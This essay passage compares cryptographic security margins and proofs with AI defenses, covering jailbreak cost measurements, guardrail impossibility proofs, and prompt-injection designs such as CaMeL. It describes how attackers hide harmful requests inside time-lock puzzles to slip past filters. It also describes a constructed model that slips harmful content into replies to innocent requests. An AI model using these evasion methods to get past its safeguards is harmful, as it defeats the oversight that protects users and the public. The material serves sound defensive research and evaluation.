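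Daniel Bernstein complains that competitions discourage large security margins, as when Serpent lost on speed. When he proposed Salsa20, he at first left out a 12-round option, because offering one beside the 20-round version would have suggested that he doubted it. The organizers of eSTREAM later selected 12 rounds anyway, and he still recommends 20. Bruce Schneier, one of Twofish's designers, also argued for more rounds. In 2009 he suggested 16 for AES with a 128-bit key, on the rule that a cipher should have two or three times as many rounds as anyone can break.

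Events since 2019 mostly support Aumasson on AES. The attack on seven rounds has become hundreds of times faster, but the nine-round version he proposed would still have two rounds to spare. His survey also includes an example that supports Bernstein. Kravatte, a fast function built from Keccak's scrambling step, originally used only four or six rounds at a time, and cryptanalysts soon found attacks well below its intended security of 2^128. Aumasson says it is unclear whether these count as breaks, since they need large amounts of data or memory.

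Who is right depends on how much computing time the rounds take. Suppose a computer spends 2 percent of its time on encryption. Removing one round from AES would save about 0.2 percent of its time, and cutting ChaCha from 20 rounds to eight would save about 1.2 percent. That seems small compared with the cost of replacing a cipher that turns out to be too weak, so Bernstein has the better argument for most computers. Aumasson's case is stronger for small devices and very heavy traffic. He also points out that an attacker who wants someone's keys will nearly always find it easier to exploit a software bug than to break the cipher.

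### Flaws that extra rounds don't fix

Adding rounds to a cipher helps only against attacks that get harder with each round. The timing attacks on AES programs described earlier work for any number of rounds.

Some mathematical attacks also work regardless of the number of rounds. Aumasson mentions the slide attack, which can work when a cipher uses the same round key in every round. If one round turns message A into message B, then one more round turns A's ciphertext into B's, however many rounds the cipher has. An attacker who finds such a pair knows the input and output of a single round, which is often enough to recover the key. AES avoids the problem by using a different round key in each round.

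A flaw in the underlying mathematics can break a design at every size. This happened to SIKE, whose largest version was supposed to withstand 2^256 operations but was broken in 11 seconds. Margins therefore protect less reliably against a new idea than against gradual progress along known lines of attack.

### Measuring how close attackers are to a learned defense

For image classifiers, the closest equivalent to a round count is the size of the change the attacker may make. Carlini and colleagues describe measuring robustness by the average size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. If that average is well above the largest change the designers claim the classifier can withstand, it has something like a security margin, although tiny changes may still fool it on many pictures.

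Evaluators can also plot accuracy against the size of the allowed change. Two classifiers might both label 70 percent of pictures correctly when an attacker may alter each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. If one is still 60 percent accurate at 12 steps and the other only 20 percent, the second is much closer to failing. The curve is also a check on the attack. An attacker who may move every value by 128 steps can turn any picture into the same plain gray, so accuracy must fall to the level of guessing by that point. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty.

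This margin is less dependable than a cipher's because a better attack lowers the whole curve. A classifier that seems safe at 12 steps can turn out to be unsafe at 4, as happened to the winning defense of the 2017 contest.

Text has no comparable limit on the attacker's changes, so researchers instead measure the resources a successful attack requires, such as messages sent to the model, hours of an expert's time, or money. The number of messages matters most when a company watches for suspicious accounts, since someone who needs 30,000 attempts is easier to notice than someone who needs ten.

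### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its team takes to break a model's safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes how his team there looks for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably extract accurate and harmful information over many exchanges with a model. The team works with the developers and reports what it finds. He compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the earlier one in about 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours for the later one. The talk is undated but mentions recent work on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

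Davies calls this a pretty rough metric. The team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes mainly reflect the developer's failure to close a known hole. The seven hours went to the harder job of finding a new attack. Both times also come from one skilled team with a growing stock of techniques, and a different team might take a day or a month.

Davies reports that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. He attributes the progress mainly to deliberate investment, such as separate filters and extra training. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack.

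His team had still broken every model it had tried. Seven hours of a skilled person's work costs less than $900 at the $250,000 a year assumed earlier. He expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods. He also says there has been much less progress in defending models whose weights attackers can change directly.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI measures the effort needed for an attack in dollars instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports a test of four models under identical conditions. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components and built a program that recombines the components automatically. They sent the models several hundred thousand prompts on subjects that included chemical, biological and cyber attacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful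 requests in one subject area. The researchers then calculated how much an attacker using the same program would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | none found below $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found below $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyber attacks alone |

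Because FAR.AI used the same method for all four models, its figures are easier to compare than Davies's hours, and easier to update when new models appear. They are less informative about a determined expert, because the program mainly recombines known techniques, while the institute's testers study their target and invent new ones. FAR.AI says that its main figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. It also held back some attacks. For the two strongest models, the $14,000 is a lower limit, and the real cost could be $15,000 or several million.

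Even the true cost of a jailbreak would have to be weighed against how often it can be reused. Someone who pays $14,000 for a universal jailbreak and uses it for 1,000 requests spends $14 per request, and could share it with others until the company blocks it. An attacker who somehow recovered one AES key could read only the messages encrypted with that key, and would have to start again for the next key.

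### Making attacks unaffordable

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, says explicitly that defenses should aim to increase the resources an attack requires. In June 2026 NIST announced his proof that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust" against adversarial prompts. He adapts the reasoning that the logician Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that no consistent system with a finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Developers can add a rule for each prompt that gets through, but some other prompt will always get past the enlarged set.

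Vassilev's proof applies to guardrails on a useful model, since a filter that rejected every message would let nothing harmful through. It also separates filters from ciphers less sharply than it may seem to, because exhaustive search would always break AES too, though the computation required is prohibitive. The proof gives no method for finding prompts that get past the guardrails and no estimate of how much searching that would take.

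Vassilev accepts this and wants developers to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can pay.

How much protection a price of $14,000 provides depends on the attacker. It would deter a curious teenager, but not a government or a criminal group that expects to steal $1 million. Vassilev notes that new exploits for ordinary software have often required a state's resources. Even if one developer raised the price to that level, an attacker could turn to a weaker model. FAR.AI says of its own results that someone who fails with one model will probably try others.

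### What it costs to double the attacker's work

Cipher designers can put an attack far beyond anyone's computing power while adding little work for users. Each extra key bit doubles the work of exhaustive search. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key multiplies that work by 2^128 and adds four rounds to AES's ten, so encryption takes about 40 percent longer. Extra rounds also make other attacks much harder. The best attacks take about 2^16 operations on five rounds of AES, 2^44 on six and 2^90 on seven. The sixth round makes the attack millions of times harder and the seventh makes it trillions of times harder again, while each adds a tenth of the full cipher's work for the user.

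The institute's increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is equivalent to adding a little more than five key bits. To make an attack take 1,000 years of an expert's working time, or about 2 million hours, a developer starting from seven hours would have to double the attacker's work about 18 times. A cipher designer would get the same increase by lengthening the key by 18 bits. The model's developer needed filters and training to gain the first five doublings, and nobody knows what the next five would require.

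Stacking several filters might seem to give a developer the same advantage a cipher designer has. If each filter misses 10 percent of attacks and the filters fail independently, three filters together miss 0.1 percent and six miss one in a million, so the attacker's chance of success shrinks exponentially while the developer's costs grow in proportion to the number of filters.

Filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same attacks, so their failures are not independent. If 5 percent of attacks fool every such filter, adding more of them will never stop more than 95 percent. An adaptive attacker will look for those attacks, much as a slide attack exploits something that every round of a cipher has in common. Developers could use different training data and a different kind of model for each filter, then measure how often the same attack gets past all of them.

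Each added filter also blocks more harmless requests. If each one wrongly blocks 1 percent of them, six independent filters block nearly 6 percent. Longer keys don't cause this problem, because a person with the right key decrypts every message correctly. A chatbot's legitimate users have no secret that sets them apart from attackers, so filters have to rely on what they write. On the present evidence, spending more on defenses increases resistance to attack, but far more slowly than lengthening a cipher's key, where each additional bit doubles the work of trying every key.

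### Does a weak version predict a strong one?

An attack on seven rounds of AES helps analysts judge the security of ten rounds because both versions repeat the same step. They can work out how many more key bytes an attacker would have to guess for each added round, and extra rounds will almost never make a cipher easier to break. Learned defenses don't clearly have either property. Doubling a filter's training changes its weights, and may introduce a weakness that the filter didn't have before.

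The evidence so far suggests that attacks on weak systems are a poor guide to the security of strong ones. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models, but the same attacks produced none for the two strongest. These models came from different companies, so the comparison isn't quite like removing rounds from one cipher. The institute's result is closer because it involves a single model. Getting past the safeguards took 10 minutes for lightly protected subjects, which gave little indication that it would take five hours for biological misuse.

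A developer could test the idea properly by training one filter design on different amounts of data, for example one, two, four and eight units, and having comparable teams of experts attack each version without seeing the others' results. If the median time to a universal jailbreak were 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the developer would know that doubling the attacker's work takes twice the data, which is a poor rate but can be measured. It could also publish the smaller versions as permanent targets. If researchers then began to break the four-unit version in minutes, the developer would have some warning about the deployed eight-unit version.

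Developers could also remove protections one at a time, much as cryptanalysts remove rounds from a cipher. Testers might attack the model with only its input filter switched off, then with only its output filter switched off, and record how long each attack takes to succeed. A protection adds no margin if removing it doesn't change the time. If removing any single protection cuts the time from seven hours to 10 minutes, the system depends on all of them, and an attacker who can reliably defeat one could break the rest in about 10 minutes.

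## Reductions to hard problems

For many schemes, cryptographers can give a reduction to a problem already believed to be hard, such as factoring the product of two large primes, instead of collecting decades of failed attacks on each new one. Analysts can then concentrate on that problem, and each year without a solution counts in favor of every scheme that depends on it.

### How a forger becomes a solver

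RSA signatures show how such a proof works. The signer publishes an exponent e and a large number n, which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can compute f(x) = x^e mod n, the remainder when x^e is divided by n, but recovering x from f(x) seems infeasible without the signer's private key. To sign a message, the signer hashes it and uses the key to find the signature s, the number for which f(s) equals the hash. Anyone can check the signature by computing f(s) and comparing it with the message's hash. With the toy values n = 33 and e = 3, the signature on a hash of 5 is 14, because 14^3 = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

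Suppose that a forger, after seeing signatures on messages of her choice, can produce a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. Bellare and Rogaway showed how a solver without the private key can use the forger to find the x for which f(x) = y, given the public function f and a number y. The solver acts as the signer and supplies every hash value the forger requests.

1. When she asks for the hash of a message, he picks a random s, computes f(s) and tells her that this is the hash. In the toy version he picks 14 and announces 5.
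2. When she asks for a signature on that message, he gives her the s he started with.
3. For one message, chosen at random, he announces y as the hash.
4. If she forges a signature on that message, her signature is a number x with f(x) = y, which is the answer he wanted.

The forger can't tell the solver from a real signer, because f(s) for a random s looks like any other random hash value. So her attack works equally well on both. If nobody can find x from y, nobody can forge signatures in this way.

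The proof depends on the solver choosing the hash values, which he can do only because the proof idealizes the hash function as a table of random numbers that he fills in as he goes. A real hash function is a fixed public algorithm, and nobody can choose its outputs.

### The bits lost in a proof

The solver succeeds only if the forger picks the one message where he planted y. If she asks for q hash values, he has to run her attack about q times. She can ask for a great many, because they take only computing time. If her attack takes 2^64 operations, nearly all of them spent on hashes, he needs about 2^64 × 2^64 = 2^128 operations to solve the underlying problem. This is consistent with the problem having 128 bits of security, so the proof doesn't rule out a forgery in 2^64 operations, which the bitcoin miners described earlier could carry out in under a minute.

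Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a better reduction for RSA. His solver plants disguised copies of y in a small share of the hash values, making each copy by multiplying y by f(r) for a random r. Because f(r) × y = f(r × x), dividing a signature on a copy by r gives x. The solver cannot sign the messages that hash to these copies, so the loss now depends on how many signatures the forger requests. If a signer issues at most 2^30 signatures, about a billion, the loss is about 2^30. A problem with 128 bits of security then guarantees 128 − 30 = 98 bits for the signature scheme.

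Koblitz and Menezes, who have criticized security proofs since 2004, define the tightness gap in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) as the solver's work divided by the attacker's work, adjusted for each one's probability of success. A reduction is tight if this ratio is small. If the hard problem takes 2^128 operations to solve, a gap of 2^30 doesn't mean that an attack of 2^98 operations exists. Somebody may find a tighter proof, or a slightly stronger assumption may close the gap.

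The gap can also reflect a real weakness. Koblitz and Menezes describe proofs that cover an attack on one particular user, but whose guarantee weakens by a factor of n when the attacker can target any one of n users. For some schemes, researchers have found attacks that are n times faster here. With a billion users, such an attack again reduces 128 bits of security to 98.

An engineer who took the proof literally would start from a problem with 158 bits of security and accept larger keys and slower signatures. According to Koblitz and Menezes, standards bodies generally ignore the gap when they recommend key sizes.

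### Assumptions that somebody could refute

In 2003 the cryptographer Moni Naor proposed judging the assumptions behind proofs by how easily someone could show that they were false. With a falsifiable assumption, a challenger can publish a random puzzle that anyone who refutes the assumption could solve, and other people can check the answer. The assumption that factoring is hard is falsifiable, since the challenger only has to publish the product of two large primes. Some proofs instead assume that anyone who produces a certain kind of output must know a certain secret. Such an assumption is much harder to refute, because nobody can inspect what an attacker knows.

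A falsifiable assumption is still weak evidence if few people have tried to refute it. Koblitz and Menezes list several proofs that rested on newly invented problems. In one case the designers claimed at least 80 bits of security, but other researchers recovered the private keys in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and in 30 minutes for another. Another scheme was supposed to have 128 bits of security, but its key was recovered in a few seconds.

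Analysts have little reason to study such problems before somebody relies on them. Solving one may not break the scheme that relies on it, because the reduction runs in only one direction. The designers can then publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem, and a cryptanalyst who spent a year on the first problem would have wasted that time.

### Schemes that rest on AES and SHA-3

AES and SHA-3 have no reduction to factoring or to any other classic hard problem. The evidence for their security is the cryptanalysis described in earlier sections. Cryptographers treat breaking them as a hard problem when they prove other schemes secure.

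One example is counter mode, a common way of encrypting long messages with AES. The sender encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on under a secret key, and combines the resulting stream with the message bit by bit, as in a one-time pad. If the stream were truly random, Shannon's proof would apply and an eavesdropper would learn nothing. An eavesdropper who learns something has therefore found a difference between AES output and random bits, which cryptographers would count as a break of AES.

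This reduction also has a loss, because AES never maps two different input blocks to the same output block under one key, while a random stream eventually repeats a block. The loss is at most about q²/2^129 for q blocks. For 2^32 blocks, or 69 gigabytes, it is 2^-65, which is negligible. Near 2^64 blocks, the guarantee disappears, however strong AES is.

Much of cryptography uses the same arrangement, including proofs that a hybrid of two schemes stays secure as long as one of them does. This arrangement concentrates trust in a few primitives, so a serious break of AES would also remove the guarantee from every scheme whose security proof depends on it.

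### The dispute over provable security

Koblitz and Menezes call "provable security" an oxymoron and would prefer the word "argument". They worry that engineers who hear of a proof will assume the matter is settled, although a security proof depends on a description of the protocol, a definition of the attacker and an assumption, any of which can be wrong.

In Bluetooth pairing, two devices agree on a secret key and each displays a six-digit number for the owner to compare. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of its security, but the proof covered a slightly different protocol. The devices exchange points on an elliptic curve, each with an x and a y coordinate. In Lindell's model the six digits depended on both coordinates, but in the real protocol they depended only on x. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker between the two devices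 could change the y coordinates without affecting the digits. With 25 percent probability, both devices then adopted a key that the attacker knew.

Another example is NMAC, a method of authenticating messages with a hash function. In 2006 Mihir Bellare concluded from a new proof that the version built on MD5 was secure against an attacker making up to 2^44 queries. Koblitz and Menezes found in 2012 that his reduction relied on a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody could feasibly find. For consistency, attackers on the hash function must be allowed the same kind of help, which lowers the guarantee to 2^22 queries, about 4 million.

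A security proof can also be correct but provide no assurance. Bernstein points out in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) that "X is as secure as X" is a valid reduction, so a rule that merely requires designers to supply a reduction cannot control any risk. Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai, who work on the theory behind these proofs, have similarly warned that the field might end up with schemes that are proven secure only by assuming that they are secure.

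Jonathan Katz defended provable security by calling it "snobbery at its purest" to reject cryptographic proofs because they fall short of the standards of pure mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes accept this point, and agree that proofs force designers to be precise, rule out whole categories of attack, and sometimes expose a weakness when an attempted proof fails.

Ivan Damgård gave the other reply in 2007, arguing that design errors usually lead to attacks that avoid solving the hard problem. Daniel Bleichenbacher, for example, broke an older standard for RSA encryption without factoring. A reduction from RSA would have excluded that attack, so Damgård concluded that designers should always aim for one. Bernstein answers that Damgård supports "usually" only with anecdotes. He makes the same objection to Koblitz and Menezes, who list many failures of provably secure schemes without counting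 the failures of other schemes. Nobody in this dispute has compared the failure rates of the two groups.

Damgård's argument seems right about the kind of mistake Bleichenbacher exploited, and Koblitz and Menezes are right that engineers shouldn't take a number from a theorem without checking the gap and the model. Bernstein suggests a way to use proofs that both sides could accept. He compared the proofs for 36 encryption methods based on lattices, the kind of mathematics behind Kyber. In his announcement of that work, *New "latticeproofs" survey paper* (Bernstein, 2019), he describes whatever the designers have not proved as a list of targets for cryptanalysts.

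### A classifier with a reduction

Developers of learned defenses could use reductions in the same way if they found a simple component that analysts could study for years. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) proposed such a component for image classifiers in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*.

The construction starts from a task with N classes of picture and trains M small classifiers. Each one learns to separate the classes into two randomly assigned groups. One might learn to tell cats, ships and frogs from everything else. The random assignments are secret, like a key. Each class has an M-bit string that records its group in each classifier. To label a picture, the system runs all M classifiers and picks the class whose string is closest to their outputs. If the outputs differ from every string in at least a fraction r of positions, the system gives no label.

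Two random strings differ in about half of their positions. An attacker who wants a cat labeled as a dog therefore has to change the answers of nearly half of the small classifiers, without knowing what any of them learned.

The security of the whole system reduces to an assumption about a single random classifier. The attacker knows the training data and method but not the random grouping, and may not send the classifier any pictures. He picks one small change to a picture to try to flip the answer. The assumption is that, with enough classes, every permitted change fails for a meaningful share δ of the possible groupings.

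The proof resembles the one for signatures. An attacker targeting a single random classifier can train M − 1 others from public data, combine them, and run an attack on the combination. Leaving out one of M classifiers rarely changes the combined answer, so the attack behaves as it would on the full system. The change it finds will probably also flip the remaining classifier's answer.

Shi and colleagues calculate from this that the attacker's chance of success against the full system is below exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²). With 500 classifiers, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, this bound is about 0.005 percent. If δ were only 0.22, it would be about 90 percent, so the guarantee depends heavily on δ, which nobody knows exactly. The published formula also leaves out a factor of N − 1 that appears partway through the proof. With ten classes (N = 10), including that factor would raise the first figure to about 0.04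 percent.

Shi and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10. They trained 40 random classifiers and tried two standard attacks, limited to changing each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The assumption held for most pairs of classes, but many pictures were vulnerable to changes that made them look like frogs to the classifiers. Shi and colleagues suspect that a network learns to detect frogs separately, whichever group they are in.

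The assumption also does poorly by Naor's standard. It concerns what happens as the number of classes grows, so no experiment with ten classes can strictly refute it, and the frog results are only informal evidence against it. At first it had been tested against only two existing attacks, whereas mathematicians have worked on factoring for centuries.

The proof covers only attackers who send all their test pictures at once, before seeing any answers. Most serious attackers would adapt each query to the previous answer. Shi and colleagues tried ten rounds of queries and the system held up well, but that result is only empirical evidence. Developers also can't easily add adversarial training, because it makes each small classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures, which requires a larger r and so weakens the guarantee.

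### Guarantees within a radius

Some defenses for classifiers need no hardness assumption. Certified robustness guarantees cover only input changes within a stated size, but they hold however much computing power the attacker has. Randomized smoothing is a widely used method, and Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the exact formula for its guarantee in 2019.

The developer adds random noise to a picture many times, asks the classifier to label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the top label appears with probability p, no change with an L2 norm smaller than R can replace it, where

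R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a bell curve has a fraction p of its area to the left. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case for the defender, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved is a flat boundary with all the noisy copies that get the right label on one side. If 90 percent of the copies are on that side, the original picture is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the boundary. If an attacker moves the picture straight toward the boundary by less than this, more than half of the noisy copies still get the right label, so the most common label stays the same.

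| Share of noisy copies with the top label | Certified radius when σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.13 |
| 90 percent | 0.64 |
| 99 percent | 1.16 |
| 99.9 percent | 1.55 |
| 99.99 percent | 1.86 |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values. If each runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who evenly spreads a change with an L2 norm of 0.64 can move every value by about 3 steps out of 255. RobustBench allows 8 steps, which corresponds to an L2 norm of 1.74. To certify a picture against every such change, the classifier would have to give the same label to 99.975 percent of the noisy copies.

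More noise gives a larger radius for the same agreement, but it also hides the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes. The developer can't compute p exactly and has to estimate it from samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the developer could claim with 99.9 percent confidence only that p is at least 0.99993. That limits the radius to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5, and labeling 100,000 copies of each picture takes a lot of computation.

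The guarantee is also only that the label will not change, so if the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate applies to the wrong label. It covers only changes that are small in the L2 norm. Rotating the picture slightly can be a large change by that measure, even though a person would barely notice it. The method is even less useful for chatbots, because limits on the size of a change mean little for text.

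A reduction covers every efficient attack on a scheme if the underlying problem is hard, while a certificate needs no such assumption but covers only a small region around each input. No learned defense yet has a guarantee as broad as a reduction's and as well supported as a certificate's.

### What a small filter cannot catch

Cryptographers have also used a reduction to show that some defenses cannot work. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) studied filters that check a user's message before it reaches a language model. They proved that, for some models, no filter works if it runs much faster than the model.

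Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest and two colleagues introduced in 1996 as a way to keep a message unreadable until a later time. A typical puzzle asks the solver to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two primes. With n = 77, starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives 16. Somebody who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead divide 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder of 4, and compute 2^4 = 16. With large primes, the person who makes the puzzle can use this shortcut to get the answer almost immediately, while everybody else has to do all the squarings. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

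In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, and hides the puzzle in a message that looks ordinary. The filter can't tell this message from an innocent one, because a filter that could would also be able to recognize the puzzles faster than the proof assumes is possible. The filter would therefore have to let the harmful message through or reject innocent messages too.

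Ball and colleagues' proof gives a method for getting past a set of guardrails, which Apostol Vassilev's proof did not. For the models they construct, producing a message that gets past the guardrails takes an attacker about as little computation as producing an ordinary one.

The assumptions are respectable by cryptographic standards. The proof needs time-lock puzzles and one-way functions to exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography already depends on them. A large quantum computer would break time-lock puzzles based on repeated squaring, but researchers have recently built others from lattice problems that may resist it.

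The result applies under three conditions:

- The filter must have far less computing time than the model. This is common in practice. Ball and colleagues note that Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models.
- The model must find and follow the hidden request. Ball and colleagues construct a model that does so, and they did not prove that any commercial model behaves the same way.
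- Innocent messages must be varied enough to hide a puzzle in. The proof doesn't cover a service that accepts only a short list of fixed requests.

Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, is stronger than the theorem, which concerns the worst case. Ball and colleagues defend this focus by considering an outside body, such as a regulator, that has to filter models whose inner workings it can't see. Such a body needs a method that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough to defeat it. Greg Gluch told Quanta that the project began with the question of whether anyone could align a model from outside without understanding it, and he thinks the answer is no.

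They also prove a theorem about filters that check the model's replies. It applies even when the filter has more computing time than the model, but only if the harm takes longer still to discover, as when a customer follows a complicated business plan and finds the damage later. The theorem doesn't apply if a filter can easily detect harmful replies, as it often can with plain instructions for a weapon.

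Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object to the setting of this second theorem, where the model itself slips harmful content into replies to innocent requests. They would not count such a model as working properly. On this reading, the theorem shows that a filter can't make such a model safe, but leaves open how well a filter protects a model that does work properly.

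Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires computing resources comparable to the model's own, together with access to its weights. They prove that a filter with fewer resources is not always enough, but nobody has proved that one with these resources would be. A filter that needed as much computation as the model would also roughly double the cost of every reply. A company could spend less by rechecking only some messages afterward with a slower filter. That couldn't stop the first harmful reply, but it could identify the user who asked for it.

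### Defining security for AI systems

Carlini complained in 2019 that machine learning security lacked definitions like Shannon's. In March 2026 Villa and colleagues tried to supply some. They treat any AI system as two procedures, one that learns a model from data and one that uses the model to turn a prompt and its context, such as emails and web pages, into a result. A rule, φ, specifies which combinations of prompt, context and result are acceptable.

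They then define two properties, completeness and security. A system is p-complete if it gives an acceptable result with probability at least p when nobody is attacking it. They define security with a game in which an attacker tries to make the system produce an unacceptable result. The definition specifies the attacker's powers, which may include seeing the model, planting material in the training data or planting text in the context. Her advantage is the probability that she wins minus the system's ordinary failure rate. If a system gives bad results 5 percent of the time on its own and 30 percent under attack, her advantage is 25 percentage points.

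This improves on an attack success rate alone because it separates what the attacker achieved from mistakes the system would have made anyway. It also requires researchers to state the attacker's powers in advance, as the threat models for image classifiers do.

Villa and colleagues also prove a result about combining a model that proposes answers with one that accepts or rejects them. If the first reliably meets one requirement under attack, such as being useful, and the second reliably judges another, such as being harmless, the combination meets both. The proof works like a reduction, since an attacker who defeats the combination must defeat one of the two models. But it gives no reason to trust either model, and neither has a record of resisting attack comparable to that of AES or factoring.

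The rule φ is the weak point of this definition. Villa and colleagues say nobody can implement it, because it has to capture what is correct, useful and harmless. Their example is an assistant that is asked about the user's next meeting and replies that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. Without a way to compute φ, people can't always agree on whether an attacker has won the game, so a claim of security under the definition is hard to falsify in Naor's sense. Goldwasser, a co-author of the filtering paper, told Quanta Magazine that she doesn't know what aligning a model with human values means, since the values "seem to be a moving target".

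Narrower rules avoid this difficulty. For example, a program can check the rule "The assistant never sends a file to an address outside the company."

### Rules enforced outside the model

Some designers of AI agents have taken this approach to prompt injection. They accept that planted instructions may fool the model, and use ordinary code to limit what it can then do. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, including Carlini, described the best-known design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

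Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the agenda in Bob's latest email to Carol. In CaMeL, one model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the agenda and send it to Carol. A separate model reads the email and extracts the agenda, but it can't send anything. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against fixed rules before carrying it out. If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger, the program has no step for doing so, and the model that read the instruction can't add one.

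The security argument is much closer to a cryptographic one than any argument available for a filter. It assumes that the software works correctly and that the rules are right, and it holds no matter how badly the model reading the email behaves. Programmers can read and test that software line by line, which they can't do with a model's weights.

The protection covers actions but not content, so a planted sentence could still make the extracted agenda false. If the user had asked the assistant to send the file to the address in Bob's email, an attacker who could alter the email could change the address, and only a rule about permitted recipients would stop her. Somebody has to write those rules, and overly strict ones stop the assistant from doing useful work.

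Villa and colleagues compare several related designs and find that some reintroduce language models into the part that is supposed to be reliable. In Conseca, a model writes the security rules for each task from trusted information, and ordinary code enforces them. But Conseca checks only one action at a time, so if the model that plans the agent's actions has read hostile text, it could propose steps that each satisfy the rules but together do harm. Progent lets a model update the rules during a task, so hostile text may cause it to relax them. FIDES, by contrast, labels data by origin and enforces its limits entirely in code.

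These designs do little against jailbreaks. Prompt injection harms the user, usually through an action that code can block. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the harm is the text of the reply, so a person or a system still has to judge what the text means.

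## What years without a break say about the chance of a later one

AES has no security reduction, and most learned defenses have neither a reduction nor a certificate, so people judge them largely by how long they have gone unbroken. The earlier illustrations assumed a rate at which analysts find flaws. Cryptographers have recorded enough failures to estimate that rate roughly, and three re-evaluations of machine learning defenses allow a comparison.

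### A formula for designs that survive

Bernstein starts from p(M), the probability that somebody publishes a break of a new design within M months of its appearance. As M grows, p(M) approaches a limit, p(∞), which is the share of designs that somebody will break sooner or later. A design that has survived for M months is then breakable with probability

(p(∞) − p(M)) / (1 − p(M)).

Suppose analysts break 30 of 100 designs within three years and another 10 later. Of the 70 designs that survive the first three years, 10 are broken later, so a survivor has about a 14 percent chance of being broken. The 30 early breaks do little harm, because nobody has to choose those designs.

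Bernstein puts p(12), the chance that a cipher is broken within 12 months, at about one third because 5 of the 15 AES candidates were broken within a year. He adds that a proper estimate would need much more data. Late breaks are harder to count because they take years to appear. In his hypothetical example, analysts break 100 of 1,000 designs in the first three years and only 10 in the next twelve. A competition that picks at random from the 900 designs that survived the first three years then has at least a 1.1 percent chance of choosing a breakable one. He asks why cryptographers worry about a 2^-64 chance that a user picks a weak key but do not obviously worry about this much larger risk.

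The risk also depends on how a committee chooses among the surviving designs. Suppose that of 100 fast designs, 40 are broken within three years and 20 more later, while of 100 slow designs, 20 are broken within three years and 5 more later. A design chosen at random from those that survive the three years then has about an 18 percent chance of being broken later, compared with 33 percent for a fast survivor and 6 percent for a slow one. A committee that always took the fastest survivor would nearly double its risk compared with choosing at random. Bernstein doesn't claim that fast designs behave this way, only that nobody has collected the data to rule it out.

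He assumes that breaks are independent and that the public eventually finds every attack that a secret attacker would find. He calls the second assumption optimistic.

### Half of the post-quantum submissions

Bernstein later collected data on a larger group, the 69 complete submissions to NIST's post-quantum competition in 2017. He counted a submission as broken if somebody had publicly shown that the security promised for its smallest proposed version was easier to defeat than AES-128 is by exhaustive search. Where published estimates left this unclear, he counted the submission as unbroken. He ignored programming errors and later repairs, and he stopped counting on November 1, 2023.

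| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complete submissions | 69 | 33 | 48 percent |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25 percent |
| Unbroken, and NIST advanced them | 28 | 10 | 36 percent |
| Unbroken, but NIST dropped them | 20 | 2 | 10 percent |

NIST listed 26 candidates for the second round. Bernstein counts 28 because he treats merged submissions as separate and excludes two whose designers had changed them to avoid known attacks.

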